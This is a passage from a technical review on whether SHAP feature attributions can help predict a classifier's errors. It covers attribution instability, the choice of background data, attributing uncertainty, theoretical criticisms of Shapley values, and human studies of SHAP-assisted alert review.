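| Rice varieties | 0.879 | 0.965 | 88% | 100% |

The uncertainty measure clearly works on the beans and rice datasets. It is less useful on wine, where the labels are subjective quality scores and the forest's uncertainty is about the same for every input.

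What it measures is less clear. If trees grow until each leaf contains a single class, every tree votes 0 or 1 in a two-class problem. When a share $p$ of the trees votes for class 1, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$. The probability gap is $|2p-1|$, so

$$p(1-p) = \frac{1 - \text{gap}^2}{4}.$$

The variance then ranks rows exactly as the probability gap does. Mikriukov and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of 15, so the match would not be exact, but it may be close. They don't compare their measure with the gap or test whether the measure predicts the classifier's errors.

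Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, looked at aleatoric uninstead. They measured a row's instability as the largest ratio, among nearby points, of the change in attributions to the change in input. On ten small public datasets, they computed the rank correlation between instability and three estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over 100 runs.

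The random forest estimate, which is the average entropy of the individual trees, correlated positively with instability on all ten datasets, from 0.14 to 0.56. The correlation for an estimate from a row's nearest neighbours ranged from −0.31 to 0.68 and was negative on three datasets. When the researchers removed the 30% of rows with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the nearest-neighbour correlation rose on eight datasets, most of all on wine, where it went from −0.31 to 0.52. The forest correlation rose on four datasets, fell on five and stayed the same on one.

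One study therefore links instability to epistemic uncertainty and the other to aleatoric uncertainty, but for forests the distinction depends partly on how deep the trees are. Suppose a forest gives a row a probability of 0.5. If half of its trees give the row 0 and half give it 1, each tree has an entropy of 0, so the forest's full 1 bit of uncertainty counts as epistemic. If every tree gives it 0.5, all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The probability gap is 0 in both cases. Growing the same trees deeper can move a row from the second case to the first even when the training data stay the same. Both studies can be read more simply as showing that attributions are unstable near the boundary between classes.

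### Changes in the background data

The choice of background can reverse the sign of an attribution. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) illustrates the background's influence with a model that adds up its inputs, so a feature's attribution is its value minus its average in the background. An input of 3 has an attribution of 3 if the background is a single row of zeros, and about −2 if the background is 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10.

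In a linear model, changing the background dataset only shifts each attribution column by a constant, and a refitted error predictor can adjust to that. An error predictor that isn't refitted would apply its old thresholds to the shifted values. In a tree model, the shift can also differ from row to row because the features interact.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) computed SHAP feature rankings for neural networks 100 times with random backgrounds of 100 rows and 100 times with random backgrounds of 1,000 rows. The rankings fluctuated less with the larger backgrounds. The most and least important features had more stable ranks than those in the middle.

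A background can also be systematically wrong, for example if it comes from last year's customers. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) treats the distribution of the features as unknown within limits and computes the range of possible attributions. It assumes that the features are independent and binary.

One of their examples is a classifier that accepts an input if at most one of its three features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0), the attribution of the third feature is

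$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_3\,(3p_1 + 3p_2 - 4p_1p_2),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the population in which feature $i$ is 1. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$ and $p_3 = 0.75$, the third feature has an attribution of 0.25 and the other two have 0.19 each. If $p_3$ is 0.25 instead, the third feature drops to 0.08 and the others to 0.15, so it goes from most to least important. The absence of a warning sign is more informative when most of the population has it.

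The formula is linear in each $p_i$ separately, so the highest and lowest attributions occur where every $p_i$ is at one end of its range. Eight features give only 256 such corners to check, but 30 give more than a billion. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can exceed a given value is NP-complete even for a single decision tree, so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

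They tested the idea on 20,640 rows of California housing data, with eight features converted to yes-or-no values. They estimated each feature's frequency from five random samples of the data and let it vary by one standard deviation around the median. Even when each sample contained 12.8% of the data, the order of the features depended on the assumed frequencies for 10 of the 20 rows they examined. The order of the three most important features was more stable, and was uncertain for four of the 20 rows with samples of 6.4%.

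### Is instability itself a sign of error?

If attributions are unstable on the same inputs where the classifier makes mistakes, instability could be a useful feature for an error predictor. None of these studies tests this against actual errors, but they do show that instability is correlated with the probability gap. The rank correlations between the gap and the 2026 interval lengths are −0.46 to −0.74, so the gap accounts for about 21% to 55% of the variation in the ranked lengths. The remaining variation could be information about errors or just noise.

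In one case, the intervals clearly contain information that the gap lacks. Suppose one leaf holds five training rows and another holds 500, and the rows in each leaf are all of one class. A single tree gives both leaves a probability of 1 and therefore the same gap. With two virtual rows, the probability could fall to 0.71 in the first leaf but only to 0.996 in the second. A prediction based on five rows is more likely to be wrong. But the number of training rows in the leaves that an input reaches would give an error predictor the same information without any attributions.

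Instability between retrained models has a similar competitor. An analyst who has ten retrained classifiers can also measure how much their raw scores disagree about a row, which is simpler and applies to any model. The variance of the score is related to the variances of the attributions by

$$\text{Var}\Bigl(v(\varnothing) + \sum_i \phi_i\Bigr) \approx \sum_i \text{Var}(\phi_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(\phi_i, \phi_j),$$

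if the base value hardly changes between models. In the example with two income columns, each attribution is 1.2 in half of the models and 0 in the other half, so each has a variance of 0.36. Their covariance is −0.36, and the total comes to 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. The attributions vary a lot while the models agree perfectly about the customer. An error predictor that took this variation as a warning would raise false alarms wherever a customer's duplicated features matter most.

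Instability is worth testing as an input only after correlated columns have been combined. The baseline for that test should be an error predictor that already uses the probability gap, the disagreement between retrained models and the leaf counts, because much of the instability in these studies may reflect only closeness to the class boundary, which the gap already measures.

### A stability test

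The test uses the running example, which has a classifier with 12 features and 15 classes, and an error predictor trained on 300 errors. The analyst changes one thing at a time and keeps everything else fixed, including the rows to explain.

| Change | How to make it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Ten new seeds, then ten bootstrap samples of the training rows | Rows, background, value function |
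| Input noise | Add noise of 5% of each numeric feature's standard deviation, ten times | Model, background |
| Background | Draw ten new samples of the same size, then one from a different period | Model, rows |
| Correlation | Repeat all of the above with correlated columns added together | Same as above |

For each change, the analyst computes Kendall's $\tau$ between the old and new attributions of every row and reports the median and the lowest tenth. If summing the attributions of correlated columns raises $\tau$ a lot, the model was only moving credit between near-duplicates, and the group totals are the better inputs.

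Rank agreement can miss important changes because it ignores signs and sizes. The attributions (3.0, −2.5, 0.5) and (3.0, 2.5, 0.5) have the same order by absolute value, so $\tau$ is 1, but only the first contains conflicting evidence. A second measure should be the average absolute change in each column, divided by that column's standard deviation across rows. The division is needed because a change of 0.1 is harmless in a column with a standard deviation of 2 but serious in one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

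Adding noise to the inputs may change the predicted class. Attributions for the predicted class then explain a different class, so comparing them with the original ones makes little sense. The analyst should count these rows separately or keep computing attributions for the original class.

The loss in AUROC matters more than either measure of agreement, since an error predictor might not use the unstable columns at all. After retraining the classifier, the analyst recomputes the error labels, because the new classifier makes different mistakes, and scores the old error predictor on the new attributions. Then the analyst refits the error predictor and scores it again. The plain predictor without attributions goes through the same steps. The results might look like this:

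| AUROC | With attributions | Without attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.925 | 0.915 |
| Retrained classifier, old error predictor | 0.880 | 0.910 |
| Retrained classifier, refitted error predictor | 0.923 | 0.914 |

In this invented example, the attributions improve performance by about 0.01 when the error predictor matches the classifier and reduce it by 0.03 when it doesn't. The plain predictor's performance barely changes with retraining. A difference of 0.01 is within the noise of a test set with 60 errors, so the analyst should average over the ten retrained classifiers before drawing conclusions from it.

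Testing the old error predictor on the same ten classifiers shows whether out-of-fold training is safe, since that training mixes attributions from several classifiers. If the predictor fails, a single held-out set is the better choice.

Fixing the seed makes training repeatable on the same data, but Caraker and colleagues warn that new data, features or settings still produce a new model that may rank the features differently. They recommend testing again after every such change. Their test trains several models and flags a pair of features if the average difference in importance is small compared with its standard error. On the breast cancer data, all 47 pairs that it flagged were unstable, but it missed most of the unstable pairs, so passing the test is only weak evidence that a pair is stable.

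The error predictor should be refitted after every update of the classifier, using labelled rows that the new classifier did not train on. Where labels arrive late, as with loans that take a year to default, the bank may have to use the new classifier for months before it has enough errors to learn from. Until then, the plain predictor, or just the probability gap, is safer. The bank could also keep the old classifier running alongside the new one, but the old classifier's attributions explain its own scores and would be of little use for predicting the new classifier's mistakes where the two disagree.

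## How attributions can mislead about uncertainty

The credit model in the first section gives an applicant with late payments and high debt a raw score of 2, or an 88% chance of default. Even if that probability is exactly right, 12% of such applicants repay, and the prediction of default is wrong for them. Those who repay and those who default have the same attributions, 1.75 for late payments and 1.25 for high debt. Even exact, stable attributions cannot separate the two groups, because they divide up the score, which is the same for both.

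### Errors with ordinary attributions

No other calculation from the same two columns could separate these groups either, but SHAP makes the problem easier to overlook because a list of sensible reasons looks like evidence that the prediction is correct. Suppose one of the applicants has just inherited money, and no column records it. Late payments and high debt are still good reasons to expect a default, even though the prediction is wrong.

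Clerical mistakes in the labels have the same effect. Suppose the classifier was right in 150 of the running example's 300 errors, and someone recorded the wrong outcome. If these mistakes fall at random among the rows, their attributions look like those of correct predictions, so an error predictor ranks each one above a random correct prediction half the time. Even if it ranked the other 150 errors perfectly, its AUROC would be only about 0.75.

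Systematic labeling mistakes are worse. If a bank's records always mark one type of fraud as normal, the classifier learns to label it normal with high confidence. The error predictor learns from the same records, so it counts these predictions as correct.

SHAP can give no credit to a feature that determines how noisy the outcome is. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, describe an outcome with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are independent. A model that predicts the mean uses only $X$, so $Z$ gets an attribution of 0, although $Z$ determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

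A classifier's attributions can be more informative about uncertainty, because noise pulls its probabilities towards one half. Suppose a feature $x$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a bank has two equally large branches. The raw score is $4x$ for records from the careful branch and 0 for records from the careless one, where outcomes are random. A record from the careless branch with $x = 1$ then has an attribution of +1 for $x$ and −1 for the branch. The branch has this attribution only if the classifier has learned that that branch's records are unreliable.

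### Values far outside the training data

A tree with a single split might give a raw score of −1 to incomes up to 50,000 and +1 to higher ones. If 60 of its 100 training rows are in the first group, the base value is −0.2, so an income of 51,000 has an attribution of 1.2. An income of ten million has the same attribution, and so does an income of a billion entered by mistake, even if the highest income in the training data is 120,000.

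The same thing happens in larger models. Under both value functions, an input affects the calculation only through the outcomes of its split tests, so two inputs with the same outcomes have identical attributions. Since the thresholds lie between training values, every extreme value has the same test outcomes as some ordinary value.

Attributions do reflect how many training rows reach a leaf. In the one-split tree, the attribution is

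$$\phi = (1 - r)(a - b),$$

where $r$ is the share of training rows in the input's leaf, $a$ is that leaf's value and $b$ is the other leaf's value. With 40 rows in the leaf, it is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With a single row it would be 1.98. But every input in the leaf gets the same number, wherever in the leaf it lies.

Adding the original features does not solve the problem if the error predictor is also a tree model, because its thresholds lie within the range of its training rows. A column that counts out-of-range values would be 0 in nearly all of those rows, so the predictor would learn little from it. A fixed rule that sends every row with an out-of-range value to a reviewer is simpler and needs no examples of errors.

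Attributions can still help detect unknown classes, as they did in the intrusion study when measured by AUROC, because a new kind of input can have ordinary values in an unusual combination. Suppose three one-split trees contribute ±2 for income, ±1 for debt and ±1 for time in the current job, and every training row with a raw score of 2 has the attributions (+2, +1, −1). A new row with (+2, −1, +1) has the same score and probability, but its pattern never occurs in the training data. An error predictor learns only from mistakes on known classes, so whether it gives that pattern a high error score is partly luck.

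### Effects that cancel

A SHAP attribution averages a feature's effect on the output over all the orders in which the features can be added, so large effects in opposite directions can cancel. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. If both are present, whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Both attributions are 0, although each feature changes the output in either order.

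Franceschi and colleagues keep the whole distribution of a feature's effects instead of its average. For a two-class model, they draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and predict class 1 if $u$ is at most the model's probability $p$ for that class. They keep $u$ the same when a feature is added, so the feature flips the prediction only if $u$ lies between the old and new values of $p$. The chance of a flip is therefore the absolute change in $p$. Averaged over the orders in which features can be added, this chance is 1 for both features in the example.

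One example is a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The forest misclassified one person, giving a probability of 0.13. The background for the attributions was a correctly classified person with a probability of 0.81. The attribution of race was close to 0, but its variance was not close to 0, which means that race flipped the prediction several times, depending on which other features were known.

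Race also affected the forest's errors on the test data. The forest correctly identified 46.1% of the high earners recorded as Black and 60.7% of those recorded as White. Changing only the recorded race changed these figures to 53.8% and 57.3%, respectively. An error predictor that relied on the race attribution would have received a value near zero for the misclassified person.

The average absolute change in probability would be a useful extra input in such cases, but TreeSHAP cannot compute it because the algorithm adds up contributions leaf by leaf, and the absolute value of a sum is not the sum of the absolute values. Computing it would require enumerating the subsets of features or sampling them.

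### Theoretical criticisms of Shapley explanations

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticizes both ways of filling in unknown features. The interventional rule relies on the model's output for impossible rows, which may be arbitrary because the model wasn't trained on any. Other researchers have exploited this to build models that discriminate on real data but whose explanations look fair.

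Computing SHAP values with conditional expectations avoids impossible rows, but the attributions then depend on which columns count as features. If the credit model had an exact copy of the debt column, the applicant's attribution for late payments would rise from 1.75 to 1.83, although no prediction would change. One proposed remedy is to count only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for this causal knowledge a serious limitation.

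Neither problem rules out using attributions as inputs to an error predictor, because even an arbitrary number can correlate with errors as long as the classifier, the columns and the background data stay the same.

Their more relevant criticism here is that when a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, SHAP splits the output equally, as in the earlier example with $2x_1x_2$, even if one feature is much larger than the other. For the model $x_1x_2$, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have an output of 3 and attributions of 1.5 and 1.5. If the classifier makes more mistakes when the first feature is large, the attributions don't reflect this, because each is just half the raw score.

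Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare SHAP with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is irrelevant under this definition if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. In one of their examples, a classifier with three yes-or-no features returns $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 1) it returns 0, and the values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ guarantee that result, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. But if all eight inputs are equally likely, the exact Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125 respectively, so $x_3$ gets a nonzero attribution even though it is irrelevant.

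*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the irrelevant one, $x_3$, has the largest absolute attribution. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* that explanations can keep using Shapley values if the definition of SHAP scores changes. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists other proposed replacements, including power indices from the study of voting. One can also defend the original scores because they compare an input with the average, and $x_3$ affects the average since the classifier uses it for half of all inputs.

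The attribution of an irrelevant feature can even help an error predictor. Suppose the true outcome depends on $x_3$ when $x_1 = 1$, but the classifier does not capture this. The attribution of $x_3$ is +0.125 for the input (1, 0, 1) and −0.125 for (1, 0, 0), so it separates the inputs on which the classifier tends to be wrong from the others. A score that was 0 for every irrelevant feature could not separate them.

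Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether a feature's attribution reveals how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score. They prove that if an attribution method has two properties, no rule for answering such questions from the attribution alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing. SHAP has both properties. It is additive, and when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

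When a model has one feature, the feature's SHAP attribution is the model's output minus its average output. Suppose one model's output is rising at the input and another's is falling, but both have an output of 1 there and an average of 0. Both attributions are then 1. The averages can be equal because each model's outputs far from the input can offset those nearby. More generally, for any local behaviour and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both.

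The guarantee fails only in the worst case over a rich class of models, and it holds for linear models, so the researchers also tested neural networks trained on eight datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing at identifying which direction to change a feature and which features the output is sensitive to. Simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data. The researchers recommend running the model on changed inputs instead.

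The theorem does not limit how well an error predictor can work, because the predictor is trained on labelled mistakes of one fixed classifier and doesn't have to predict what would happen if a feature changed. The theorem does matter when an analyst uses a flagged row's attributions to decide what to correct.

### Attributing the uncertainty itself

Watson and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the uncertainty of a prediction instead of its score. In their experiments, the value function is the average entropy of the predictions when only some features are known. The attributions then add up to the difference between this prediction's entropy and the average entropy. In the credit model, the entropies are:

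| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Late payments | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The model's average uncertainty is 0.376. For an applicant with late payments and high debt, SHAP attributes an increase of 0.049 to the late payments, because they alone leave the outcome in doubt, and a decrease of 0.060 to the high debt, because it makes a default much more likely. With an ensemble, the same method can explain epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately.

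In one experiment, Watson and colleagues generated data in which five features determined the average outcome and five others determined the noise. They trained one XGBoost model to predict the outcome and another to predict the size of the first model's errors. The first model's attributions were close to 0 for the noise features, and the second model's were close to 0 for the other five. The second model is an error predictor for regression, so SHAP is used here to explain an error predictor rather than to supply its inputs.

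They also added noise to one random feature in the test data of four small classification datasets. The altered feature received large positive or negative uncertainty attributions, but the noise rarely pushed values outside the training range. A tree model's entropy depends on the same split tests as its score, so a value far outside that range would get the same uncertainty attribution as one just past the last threshold. Confident errors are also a problem, because their entropy is low.

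Uncertainty attributions might improve an error predictor, but like ordinary attributions they divide up a number that the predictor can already compute from the probabilities. They therefore also need to be compared with a plain predictor. A related method, LossSHAP, addresses mistakes directly by attributing the classifier's loss. It requires the true label, so it can help explain past errors but cannot supply inputs for new predictions.

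Simple adaptations of SHAP to uncertainty have done badly on images. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) got better results in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*. Their method starts from a similar image that the classifier is sure about, follows a path of realistic images to the original, and adds up the changes in entropy along the path.

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a different approach. They ran a neural network many times with random parts switched off, explained each run, and took the variance of a feature's attribution as its contribution to the uncertainty. On wine data with 11 features, they checked whether repeating the procedure gave the same feature order. They also moved one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and checked whether that feature rose in the ranking.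 In this second test, a move from eighth place to second scores 0.75, and a fall from fourth to sixth scores −0.5.

| Attribution method | Rank correlation between repeats | Change in rank of the altered feature |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.719 |
| SHAP, estimated by sampling | 0.005 | −0.498 |
| LIME | 0.128 | −2.012 |

The SHAP result is probably mostly sampling noise. Schiller and colleagues measured how evenly the uncertainty was spread over the 11 features, and SHAP scored 2.38, where a perfectly even spread would score 2.40. They expected this because the method assumes attributions without randomness, and they included SHAP and LIME to test whether the metrics would detect the flaw. Exact attributions for an ensemble of tree models would not have this noise, but correlated features could still make them vary even when the models agree on the prediction.

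The evaluation gives less support for the metrics. On images of handwritten digits, the altered parts fell in the ranking under every method, including the gradient-based ones. Two metrics of whether uncertainty is attributed to the right features were almost uncorrelated.

### People who judge alerts with SHAP

Arslan and colleagues expected algorithms to find false alarms in SHAP values because human analysts can, but SHAP explanations made little difference to people's accuracy in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019). In that study, 102 students each judged whether ten positive predictions were right. The predictions came from a random forest trained on census data with five features. The students judged each case first from the feature values and the model's confidence, and then again with a SHAP explanation. They were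 right 59% of the time without the explanation and 61% with it, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. In a separate round, SHAP didn't change how much mental effort the students reported.

The participants were students, not fraud analysts, and five features may be too few for an explanation to save any work. Seeing each case twice may also have encouraged people to keep their first answer. A second experiment showed each case only once to each of 57 people, used 13 features, and again found no significant difference. Its estimate was much less precise, though. The 95% interval for the effect of SHAP runs from about halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

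SHAP did change how people reasoned. In one case, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned a student's absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw that absences had a large attribution. In written reflections on the first experiment, groups treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was right, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence when the explanation seemed odd. This reasoning fails for the applicant who repays despite late payments and high debt, because the explanation is intuitive even though the prediction is wrong. Apart from the feature values, the groups cited the model's confidence most often.

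Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.
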